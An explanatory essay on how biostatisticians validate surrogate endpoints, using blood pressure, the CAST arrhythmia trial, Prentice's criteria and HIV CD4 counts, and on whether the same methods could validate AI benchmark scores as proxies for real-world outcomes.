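# Statistical validation of surrogate endpoints, and whether it could certify AI benchmarks

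## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials and proxies in AI evaluation

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they care about. That outcome, called the true endpoint, is a death, a stroke, or anything else that changes how long patients live or how they feel and function. The textbook example is blood pressure, used as a surrogate for stroke. Blood pressure takes a minute to measure, and a trial that compares readings can finish years before one that counts strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

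A drug can improve the surrogate but do nothing for the patient, or do harm. In the late 1980s biostatisticians began to work out what evidence would justify using a surrogate, partly because researchers running AIDS trials needed quick measurements they could trust, as Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) recount in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* People who evaluate AI systems now have a similar problem. Test scores are easy to get, but evaluators want to know about capabilities and harms outside the test, and they often assume the two are linked.

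### Why trials use surrogates

To find out whether a drug prevents strokes, researchers randomize participants, which means assigning each one by chance to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. On average, randomization makes the groups alike in everything except the drug, including traits nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the drug, as Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest*. That difference is called the treatment effect, and a drug has a separate one for each outcome, such as blood pressure or strokes.

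Strokes are rare enough that measuring a drug's effect on them takes a large, long trial. Lassere and colleagues collected 18 randomized trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. One of them, SHEP, was published in 1991 and followed 4,736 people, with an average age of about 72, for four and a half years. There were 163 strokes among the 2,371 people in the control group (6.9 percent) and 106 among the 2,365 in the drug group (4.5 percent), a relative reduction of 35 percent. Systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading) fell by 12.4 mmHg more in the drug group than in the control group.

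Using blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs. For a rough calculation, assume that changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg across people, and that researchers want a 90 percent chance of detecting effects of SHEP's size at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formulas then give about 55 people per group for a trial that compares blood pressure and nearly 2,000 per group for one that compares strokes. The difference arises because every participant provides a blood pressure reading, but more than nine in ten never have a stroke during the trial.

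Surrogate endpoints also make trials shorter. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial that measured blood pressure two months after randomization, although its investigators were ultimately interested in stroke, heart disease and death. Waiting for those outcomes can also be unethical, because once doctors have drugs that prevent strokes, researchers can hardly give half of a high-risk group a placebo for years and count the strokes. The glossary entry *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) makes this point about blood-pressure drugs. But smaller and shorter trials also give less information about a drug's harms, as Manyara and colleagues note.

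Hazards and hazard ratios recur in this field. A hazard is the rate at which an event such as a stroke happens among people who have not yet had one. A hazard ratio is the treated group's hazard divided by the control group's, so 1 means no difference, and 0.65 means that, at any given moment, treated people are having strokes at about two-thirds of the control rate. Unlike a comparison of 4.5 percent with 6.9 percent, the hazard ratio also takes account of when the strokes happened.

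R² ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another accounts for. Its meaning depends on what each data point represents. If each point is a patient, R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the same patient's outcome. If each point is a whole trial, R² measures how accurately researchers can predict a treatment's effect on the true endpoint from its effect on the surrogate. The same surrogate can have a high R² across patients and a low R² across trials.

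### Three meanings of "S predicts T"

Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. Someone who remarks that S predicts T may mean any of these:

- S correlates with T: people with higher blood pressure have more strokes.
- S lies on the causal path to T: high blood pressure brings strokes about, and a drug that lowers it prevents some of them.
- The effect of treatment on S predicts the effect of treatment on T: from how far a drug lowers blood pressure, one can tell how many strokes it will prevent.

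Only the claim about effects justifies running a trial on S alone, because the decision is about a treatment. Drug regulators have long distinguished the three claims. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* reports that the International Conference on Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules between countries, weighs biological plausibility, prognostic value in epidemiological studies, and trial evidence that effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome.

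Correlation is the easiest of these to establish and the least useful. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 people have damaged arteries, which raise their systolic pressure to 170 mmHg and give them a 10 percent risk of stroke. The other half have a pressure of 140 mmHg and a 4 percent risk. If the arterial damage does all the harm, a drug that lowers everybody's pressure by 10 mmHg without changing their arteries prevents no strokes, and 70 people have one whether or not they all take it. But someone who had only plotted strokes against pressure would see six percentage points of added risk for 30 mmHg, and might expect the drug to prevent 20 strokes.

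Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) call this confounding in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. Traits that affect both S and T make the two correlate across people, whatever the treatment does. Researchers can adjust only for the traits they know about. Real blood pressure is a better surrogate than the invented one, but trials such as SHEP were needed to show this.

If the marker lies on the causal path, that worry goes away, but others remain. A drug might prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure but also cause them by promoting clots. Its net effect on T depends on both routes, and S captures only the first. (The Prentice criteria, an early formal test for surrogates, in effect require that no such second route exist.) Even without a second route, researchers often do not know how large or lasting a change in the marker must be for patients to benefit, as *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics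 Development* points out.

Doctors can also break the link by acting on the surrogate reading. Suppose researchers record blood pressure at two months, and doctors then prescribe extra drugs to everyone whose pressure is still high, most of them in the placebo group. The extra drugs shrink the difference in later strokes but leave the recorded two-month difference in blood pressure unchanged. Buyse and colleagues call such treatment changes "arguably the most important reason" why effects on a surrogate fail to carry over to the final outcome. This can happen even when S transmits the whole effect of the original drug.

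The claim about effects therefore needs separate evidence, usually from many randomized trials that each measured both S and T. Researchers can then check whether the treatments that changed S the most also changed T the most. Biostatisticians call the strength of this match the trial-level association. Across the 17 trials that reported systolic pressure, Lassere and colleagues found an R² of 0.37 between the reduction in pressure and the reduction in strokes, before adjusting for measurement error. For deaths from any cause, R² was 0.06.

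So the claim has to be judged separately for each pair of S and T. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists blood pressure as a validated surrogate for mortality as well as for stroke, which seems at odds with that second figure. I would not make much of the discrepancy, because a low R² from 17 trials is compatible with blood-pressure drugs saving lives. But those trials give little basis for predicting the size of a drug's effect on mortality from the size of its effect on blood pressure.

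Effects on S can also predict effects on T when S is not on the causal path, as Buyse and colleagues note. For example, a family of drugs might relax the arteries, which both lowers blood pressure and separately protects the brain. The drop in pressure would then predict the benefit without causing it. That would be enough to judge another drug of the same family, but not one that lowers pressure in some other way. This is one reason to want a known mechanism as well as a set of trials. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, finds that vaccine researchers mostly reason along the causal path, while cancer researchers mostly compare effects on S with effects on T.

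### The AI counterpart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, for example, consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A regulator wants to know whether a system could help someone make a weapon, or whether following its advice will harm patients. A benchmark score used as a stand-in for such a capability or harm is an AI proxy.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, observe that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world utility, often without enough evidence that the relationship holds. They argue that a high GPQA score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions but gives little support to the claim that it reasons at graduate level. Regulators also increasingly use benchmarks to assess potential harms to society, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*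 (2025). Even on a well-made safety test, a 1 percent failure rate means something very different for a rare kind of request than for a common one, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out.

The medical vocabulary carries over to AI evaluation once there is a comparison to make. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats each change to an AI system as the equivalent of a medical trial. Its running example is a customer-support assistant. S is the change in the share of test replies that an automated judge marks as resolving the customer's problem, and T is the change in the share of real problems that stay resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days.

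Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a working version of this at Meta. They run each candidate version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed test cases, and a classifier estimates from each response how likely a user is to return within six hours. They then compare the resulting score differences with seven-day engagement in randomized experiments on real users. Engagement is a commercial outcome, so a regulator would want a different T but would need the same design.

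The table below sets out three comparisons. The row on model versions follows Schultzberg; the other two extend his mapping by analogy.

| Comparison | Z (treatment) | S (AI proxy) | T (true endpoint) | "A trial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version against old | Which version a user gets | Difference in benchmark score between versions | Difference in what happens to users, such as problems that stay resolved | One version change, with both a benchmark run and a randomized experiment |
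| Safeguard on against off | Whether a filter or refusal training is active | Difference in the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer | Difference in harm that people do or suffer through real use | One safeguard, with harm counted under both conditions |
| People with AI access against people without | Access to the system | The model's score on a test of the task, set against unaided people's scores | Difference in what people achieve at the real task (uplift) | One randomized study of one system and one task |

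The analogy with drug trials fits some rows better than others. Product teams routinely randomize model versions, but nobody is likely to switch off a safeguard against serious misuse for a random half of users to measure the harm, so it may not be possible to measure T in that row by experiment. In the access row, people without the AI system have no score that corresponds to the model's, whereas everyone in a drug trial has a blood pressure.

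All three rows share a related difficulty. In medicine, S and T usually come from the same patient. A benchmark scores a model's outputs, but the outcome concerns people who may never have typed anything like a test question. Schultzberg concludes that there is ordinarily no shared unit on which to check whether S and T agree for each individual. Researchers can still compare effects across system changes, because each change has one effect on the score and one on the outcome.

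Most existing evidence for benchmarks is correlational. According to Schultzberg, standard validation checks whether an automated judge agrees with human graders on single answers, or whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as people would. A large, carefully trained model will tend to do well both on tests and in use, much as damaged arteries were associated with both high readings and strokes in the invented population. That correlation is weak evidence about what happens when a developer changes one thing, and weaker still if the developer chose the change because it raised the score.

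Evidence that a score can replace an outcome must establish which decisions the score can be used for and for how long. In medicine, that evidence applies to a particular setting. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* states that a surrogate is useful only when the clinical endpoint, class of intervention and population are specified. The FDA warns that some therapies that improved a validated surrogate in one setting proved ineffective or harmful in another, usually through effects that the surrogate did not measure. For AI, the equivalent restriction is to a class of interventions, meaning system changes similar enough that the results of past changes help predict the results of the next. Prompt revisions to a support assistant might form such a class, but it is much less clear that a newly trained model would belong in it.

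Regulators can also stop accepting a surrogate. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* omits surrogates that once supported accelerated approval, a faster provisional route, if later trials failed to confirm the benefit. AI developers change their systems far faster than doctors change their drugs, and a team that releases changes based on scores alone stops collecting the outcome data that would show if the scores no longer predicted outcomes. Schultzberg proposes continuing to test a random fraction of those changes in a full experiment.

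## Heart-rhythm drugs: the Prentice criteria and the surrogate paradox

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. These beats come too early, start in the heart's lower chambers, and often cause no symptoms. Doctors expected that reducing them would prevent sudden deaths, so they used the beats as a surrogate endpoint. In a randomized trial, however, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

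### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The case for suppressing the beats was reasonable. Between 8 and 15 percent of Americans who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably caused by a lethal heart rhythm. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) pointed out that patients with frequent extra beats had a higher risk of death regardless of how well their hearts pumped. It was also plausible that a small disturbance of rhythm could set off a large one.

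There was much less evidence about whether rhythm drugs reduced deaths. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the rhythm. Trials of other rhythm drugs were mostly small, and none had shown a significant benefit. The FDA had nevertheless approved encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed the beats, for life-threatening rhythms and, more cautiously, for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

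To test the assumption, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) first ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. In 1987 it started enrolling patients in the full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder worn for 18 hours or more, and their hearts had to pump out no more than a set fraction of their blood with each beat. The extra beats caused them no symptoms or only mild ones.

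Before randomization, every patient tried the drugs openly. Investigators then randomized only the patients who tolerated a drug and whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent. Of the 2,309 people who entered the open phase, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed and then received a drug or a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). So CAST tested the drugs in the patients for whom the surrogate looked most encouraging.

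The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data in April 1989. After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0 percent), a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to prevent death or cardiac arrest from a disturbed rhythm, but 33 patients on the drugs had one of these outcomes, compared with 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Pratt and Moye wrote in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the result was all the more surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a disturbed rhythm.

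The final analysis covered a few more patients. In it, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The causes of death were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from a disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
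| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The usual explanation is that the drugs suppressed harmless irregular beats but sometimes provoked lethal ones, a risk doctors already knew about. But the drug group also had more deaths from other cardiac causes, mostly shock after a new heart attack, and the two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure. The investigators concluded that they did not know the mechanism.

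A third drug, moricizine, looked acceptable in 1989, so the trial continued with moricizine alone under the name CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators enrolled patients with weaker hearts and more serious rhythm problems, and gave some patients a placebo from the first dose. In the original design, everyone took an active drug during the open phase, so there was no comparison group for deaths in that phase. With a comparison group, the investigators found excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine, and they stopped the trial early. In the longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

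Nobody counted the deaths the drugs caused outside the trial, so any estimate has to come from applying the trial's results to everyone who took them. Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that the mistake caused thousands of deaths. Applied to 200,000 people, the excess of 4.8 percentage points in the final analysis gives 9,600 deaths in ten months. But many of those people were taking the drugs for other conditions, and their risk could have been quite different. Thousands of deaths seems plausible, but a more exact estimate seems unjustified.

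### Prentice's definition

*Statistics in Medicine* published Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989) in the same month that the safety board met. The paper, which most later work on surrogates starts from, proposed a formal definition of a surrogate endpoint and conditions for meeting it. The timing was a coincidence, since Prentice had finished revising the paper in October 1988 and did not know about the CAST deaths.

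Prentice was responding to three papers on surrogates in cancer, heart disease and eye disease that defined a surrogate more loosely. One, for instance, required it to correlate with the true endpoint well enough to justify using it as a substitute. Prentice wanted a definition based on the purpose of a trial, which is to test the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. So he called S a surrogate for T if a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on S" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on T". He considered also requiring that researchers be able to infer the size of the effect on T from the size of the effect on S, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

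He then gave two conditions that researchers can check more directly:

- Independence: once S is known, T does not depend on the treatment. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).
- Prognosis: S carries information about T. In symbols, P(T | S) ≠ P(T).

(Prentice wrote both in terms of hazards, with S standing for the whole history of the surrogate up to a given moment. The simpler version above is enough to follow the argument.)

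The death risk in a treatment group is an average of the risks at each state of the surrogate, weighted by the proportion of the group in that state. Under the independence condition, a given state carries the same risk in the drug group as in the control group. The two groups' death risks can then differ only if the proportions differ, so a drug that affects T must also affect S.

A researcher who has measured only S needs the reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on T. Berger (2004) showed in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that the independence condition does not justify this inference, contrary to what many people believed. For example, if every state carried the same risk, moving people between states would not affect T. The prognosis condition rules out this case.

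Both conditions are still not quite enough, because a drug can change S in ways whose effects on deaths cancel out. Suppose patients have no extra beats, some, or many, with death risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Among 1,000 untreated patients, 200 have none, 600 have some and 200 have many, which gives 10 + 60 + 40 = 110 deaths. A drug moves 200 people from "some" to "none" and 100 from "some" to "many". The groups now number 400, 300 and 300, which gives 20 + 30 + 60 = 110 deaths. The drug has changed S and both conditions hold, but it has had no effect on deaths. Prentice excluded such cases by an explicit restriction. He thought the restriction would usually be harmless, but said that researchers must justify it from what they know about how risk varies with S.

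Cancellation cannot happen when S has only two states. Any change in S then moves people, on balance, from one state to the other, and if the risks differ, the number of deaths must change. Conversely, for a test on S to be valid whatever share of patients starts in the bad state, each state must carry the same risk in both groups, which is the independence condition. This is why biostatisticians say that the conditions are equivalent to the definition only for binary endpoints. Blood pressure, tumour size and counts of extra beats are not binary, so the extra restriction matters for most real surrogates.

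Prentice also insisted that a variable is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs. Smoking history might work for comparing anti-smoking courses, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers. He allowed that evidence from one comparison could support a surrogate's use for closely related treatments. In his example, a surrogate that held when comparing one mammography programme with no screening might also hold for variations on that programme.

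The screening example also shows how demanding the independence condition is. If S is a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer and T is death from breast cancer, women without an advanced diagnosis must have the same risk of death whether or not they were in the screening programme. In practice, the category must therefore be broad enough to include nearly every cancer likely to kill. But women with an advanced diagnosis must also have the same risk in both groups, so the category must be narrow enough that screening does not affect how severe an "advanced" cancer is. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

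Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a variable would meet his conditions. His evidence was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large trial in which the treated group had lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. One possible reason is that risk takes time to fall after the risk factors improve. Someone who quits smoking at 50 is still at higher risk than someone who never smoked, even though both are now recorded as non-smokers.

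### A worked example

Suppose patients are either in a bad surrogate state (frequent extra beats) or a good one. The risk of death is 0.20 in the bad state and 0.05 in the good state. In the control group, 60 percent of patients are in the bad state, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. If a drug cuts that share to 30 percent and has no other effect on the risk of death, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095.

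Now suppose the drug is also toxic and adds 0.06 to the risk of everyone who takes it, whatever their rhythm. The overall risk is then 0.095 + 0.06 = 0.155, which is higher than without the drug. The table gives the same figures per 1,000 patients.

| | Control | Drug without toxicity | Drug with toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the bad state | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Death risk in the bad state | 20% | 20% | 26% |
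| Death risk in the good state | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Total deaths | 140 | 95 | 155 |

A trial that measured only the surrogate would give the same result for the toxic drug as for the harmless one. Correlations would not distinguish the drugs either, because in every column patients in the bad state die more often than patients in the good state, so S is prognostic for T even among people taking the toxic drug. The toxicity shows up in the two middle rows, where patients in the same state have different risks depending on whether they took the drug, which violates the independence condition.

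The same reasoning applies to CAST, even without each patient's rhythm recordings, if we treat the extra beats as either suppressed or not. Suppression was more common in the drug group, and patients with fewer extra beats generally had a lower risk of death. If the independence condition had held, the drug group would have had fewer deaths. It had more, so the condition failed.

Prentice's definition concerns only whether a drug has an effect, not the direction of that effect. With a toxicity of 0.06, the drug raises the death rate, so a researcher who infers from S that "the drug affects deaths" is correct. With a toxicity of 0.045, the benefit and harm cancel exactly, and the same inference is false. Patients care about the direction, and later work on the surrogate paradox focuses on it.

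### Why a passed test proves little

A researcher with data on both S and T can test the independence condition. For breast screening, Prentice suggested a model of death rates with one term for the effect of screening among women who have been diagnosed with advanced cancer and another for its effect among women who have not. The condition holds if both terms are zero, so the researcher estimates them and tests whether they differ significantly from zero.

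This test can only reject the condition, not confirm it. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with independence, but in a small trial they will also be compatible with large violations. In the worked example, a toxicity of 0.045 is enough to cancel the drug's entire benefit. A trial with 200 patients per group would have roughly a 30 percent chance of detecting that toxicity by comparing patients in the same surrogate state. About seven times in ten, the researchers would find no significant violation and might declare the surrogate validated.

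They would need about 1,000 patients per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that toxicity. A trial that skipped the surrogate and compared deaths would need about 1,070 per group to detect the non-toxic drug's benefit with the same probability. At least with these numbers, checking the surrogate properly takes about as many patients as doing without it. Checking it is worthwhile only if researchers can then use the surrogate for other drugs, and Prentice's restriction to particular treatments limits that use.

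Randomization makes the drug and control groups alike at the start, but the surrogate is measured afterwards, and comparing only patients with the same reading undoes some of that balance, however large the trial. A patient who still has frequent extra beats despite taking the drug may have a more badly damaged heart than a control patient with the same number of beats. The two would then have different risks even if the drug did nothing except suppress extra beats. This kind of error could in principle also hide a real toxic effect. The Encyclopedia of Cancer's *Prentice Criteria* (2011) describes the independence condition as a single pathway from treatment to true endpoint that runs through the surrogate. The statistical condition matches that description only when nothing else influences both S and T.

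Prentice accepted that data would rarely settle the matter and said researchers would typically also need biological arguments. Other statisticians tried to estimate how much of the effect S captures, instead of asking whether it captures all of it. This approach became known as the proportion explained.

The same condition applies when AI predictions are used as surrogates. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model trained on untreated patients to predict an outcome such as heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers run the model on recordings from before and after a treatment and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. This works only if a given recording indicates the same risk in a treated patient as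 in an untreated one. Dean and colleagues stress that this is a much stronger requirement than accurate prediction, and that researchers cannot test it without outcomes from treated patients. A model trained on untreated heart-attack survivors might well have learned that fewer extra beats mean lower risk, and then rated patients on flecainide as safer. Where the assumption is doubtful, Dean and colleagues propose measuring real outcomes in a small number of patients and using them to correct the predictions.

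### The surrogate paradox

In 2007, Chen, Geng and Jia named the CAST pattern the surrogate paradox. It occurs when a treatment improves S, and better values of S are associated with better values of T, but the treatment makes T worse. In 2013, VanderWeele described three ways this can happen.

In a **direct effect**, the treatment harms T by a route that does not involve S. The toxic drug in the worked example does this, and most accounts of CAST assume that encainide and flecainide did too.

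**Confounding of S and T.** Here the treatment acts on T only through S, but researchers have misread the effect of S because another trait affects both S and T. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have damaged hearts, and that extra beats are slightly protective. Heart damage makes extra beats much more common, so 450 of the 500 patients with damaged hearts have them, compared with 50 of the 500 with healthy hearts. For patients with damaged hearts, the risk of death is 20 percent with extra beats and 22 percent without. For patients with healthy hearts, it is 2 percent with extra beats and 4 percent without.

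Of the 500 people with extra beats, 91 die, compared with 29 of the 500 without. Yet a drug that suppressed the beats in everybody, with no side effects, would raise the number of deaths from 120 to 130. In the previous section's example of damaged arteries, confounding made a useless drug look useful. Confounding strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of S's effect can make a harmful drug look useful.

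**The treatment can move S in the wrong people.** The treatment improves S on average, and improving S helps T on average, but the people whose S improves are not the people whose T benefits from a better S. This is harder to see because it requires neither a side effect nor confounding.

Suppose 1,000 patients include 800 of type A and 200 of type B, and nobody can tell the types apart. In type A, the risk of death is 10 percent with or without the extra beats. In type B, it is 40 percent with the beats and 10 percent without. Half the patients of each type have the beats if untreated. A drug reduces that share to 20 percent in type A but raises it to 80 percent in type B.

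| | Type A (800) | Type B (200) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra beats, untreated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| With extra beats, on the drug | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Deaths, untreated | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Deaths, on the drug | 80 | 68 | 148 |

The drug cuts the number of people with extra beats by more than a third, but 18 more people die. In the untreated group, 16 percent of people with extra beats die, compared with 10 percent of those without. That association is entirely causal, because extra beats are equally common in both types of patient. If researchers could identify type B patients, they would notice the problem by looking at the surrogate in that group alone. The large improvement in type A hides it in the overall figures.

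An AI benchmark seems especially open to this last problem, because its score is an average over test questions. A new version of a medical assistant might give better answers to many routine questions, where mistakes rarely hurt anyone, and worse answers to a few questions about emergencies. The average score could then go up while more patients come to harm. Evaluators who know which questions matter can report those results separately, but the doctors in the example could not do the same with their patients. A new version could also cause harm by the direct route. If it is more persuasive, users may act on its remaining mistakes more often, and a score that counts correct answers will not reflect this.

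The independence condition fails in all three numerical examples. In the last one, patients with extra beats have a 16 percent risk of death if untreated and a 25 percent risk on the drug. When S has two states and the independence condition holds, the paradox is impossible, because moving people into the lower-risk state must reduce deaths. Prentice's conditions therefore protect against the paradox in principle, but a researcher can confirm that they hold for a new drug only by recording deaths among people who take it, and those data make the surrogate unnecessary.

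### Estimating the risk of a paradox

Later statisticians looked for weaker conditions that would still rule the paradox out. Wang and Taylor gave three in 2002. Better values of S must always go with better expected T, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of S in the good direction, and at any given value of S treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. Together these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so, as Hsiao and Parast point out, researchers are left unsure what to do when one of them fails, since the surrogate might still be safe to use.

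Their more basic complaint is that researchers check such conditions in the wrong study. A study that validates a surrogate has measured both S and T, so researchers already know whether the paradox occurred in it. They need to know whether it will occur in the next study, in which they plan to measure only S. In 2015, Elliott and colleagues proposed a method that uses the trial-level association in past trials to estimate the probability of a paradox in a new one. It also estimates how much S must improve to make harm to T unlikely. The method assumes that S and T are normally distributed and linearly related, which may not be true.

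Hsiao and Parast's own method, from April 2026, relaxes those assumptions. It starts from several completed studies that measured both endpoints, and works roughly as follows:

1. For the treated and control groups separately, estimate a curve that gives the average T at each value of S.
2. Estimate how much that curve varies from one completed study to the next.
3. In the new study, take the values of S that researchers actually measured, and draw a plausible curve for each group, allowing for as much variation as the past studies showed.
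4. Use the curves to generate artificial values of T for both groups, and calculate the treatment effect.
5. Repeat this, for example, 500 times, and record how often the effect is harmful.

If 40 of the 500 runs come out harmful, the estimated probability of a paradox is 0.08. Hsiao and Parast call this the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a high value means the surrogate is not resilient.

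This is more useful than a verdict of "valid" or "not valid", because a regulator can weigh an 8 percent chance of harm against the delay of waiting for deaths. The method also accounts for some direct effects. If past drugs of the same kind had a toxic effect that did not show up in S, treated patients in those studies will have done worse than control patients with the same S, and the separate curves will reflect that.

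But step 3 assumes that the new study's curves come from the same family as the past curves and vary about as much. A drug that is toxic in a way none of the earlier drugs were would break that assumption, and the new study's measurements of S would not reveal it. Also, with only three or four past studies, researchers can hardly tell how much the curves vary, and Hsiao and Parast prove that their estimate converges on the right answer only as the number of studies grows.

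Neither requirement would have been easy to meet for encainide and flecainide in 1987. Earlier trials of rhythm drugs were mostly small, and the pilot study that included these two split its 500 patients among four drugs and a placebo. An estimate from that evidence would probably have been too uncertain to support approving the drugs based only on their effect on extra beats. That uncertainty would have been a reason to run CAST before 200,000 people were taking them.

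## CD4 counts in HIV trials: the proportion of a treatment effect explained

A surrogate that fails Prentice's independence condition may still account for most of a drug's effect. In 1992 three researchers at the US National Cancer Institute proposed a way to estimate the proportion of the effect that a surrogate explains. HIV researchers had an urgent use for this measure because they wanted to judge new drugs by patients' CD4 counts but did not know how much of a drug's benefit those counts would capture.

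### Why CD4 counts looked suitable

HIV infects and destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. As the number of these cells in the blood (the CD4 count) falls, infections that a healthy immune system would stop become dangerous, and a patient who develops one of the serious ones has AIDS. AIDS usually takes years to develop, but a laboratory can detect a change in the CD4 count within weeks of the first dose of a drug.

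*The prognostic value of cellular and serologic markers in infection with human immunodeficiency virus type 1* reported that CD4 counts also predicted who would fall ill. In its four-year study of 395 HIV-positive men who started without AIDS, they were the best single predictor of progression, ahead of several other blood markers. Zidovudine, the first approved drug against the virus, raised CD4 counts and, in its first placebo-controlled trial, reduced deaths among people with advanced disease.

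Jacobson, Bacchetti and Kolokathis (1991), in *Surrogate markers for survival in patients with AIDS and AIDS related complex*, suggested using the CD4 count at 8 to 12 weeks as a surrogate in trials of HIV drugs. Among 38 patients with a poor outlook before treatment, they estimated that 49 percent of those who responded well on both CD4 count and a second blood marker would be alive after two years, compared with 18 percent of the rest. But all these patients were taking zidovudine, so those who responded may have lived longer because they were more robust to begin with.

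### The Concorde trial

Concorde tested whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start zidovudine at once. Investigators in the UK, Ireland and France randomized 1,749 people to immediate zidovudine or to a placebo. The placebo group could switch to zidovudine if they developed AIDS or the milder illness then known as AIDS-related complex. After a rule change in 1989, they could also switch if their CD4 counts stayed low. Half the participants had more than 3.3 years of follow-up. The Concorde Coordinating Committee (1994), in *Concorde*, reported these results:

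| | Immediate zidovudine (877) | Deferred zidovudine (872) |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count at three months (cells per microlitre) | +20 | −9 |
| Deaths | 96 | 76 |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 |
| AIDS-related complex, AIDS or death | 267 | 284 |

The gap of about 30 cells lasted for at least three years and was far too large to be due to chance. The hazard ratio for AIDS or death was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.24), so the drug's effect on CD4 counts brought no detectable reduction in that risk. The committee pointed out that if the investigators had treated a fall in CD4 count as the main outcome, they might have stopped the trial early and wrongly declared success.

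The committee did not know why the two outcomes diverged. Zidovudine might have pushed poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, or the rise might have been too small and brief to help. Doctors may also have affected the outcomes, because they gave drugs to prevent a common AIDS pneumonia mainly to patients with low counts. In the deferred group, 335 people started these drugs, compared with 278 in the immediate group. Some patients therefore got extra protection because their CD4 counts were lower. Buyse and colleagues warned that this problem can arise when doctors act on a surrogate.

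The answer can also depend on the choice of true endpoint. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* reported on an American trial among people with early symptoms. Twenty-eight patients who took zidovudine early progressed to AIDS, compared with 48 who took it late, but early treatment did not improve survival.

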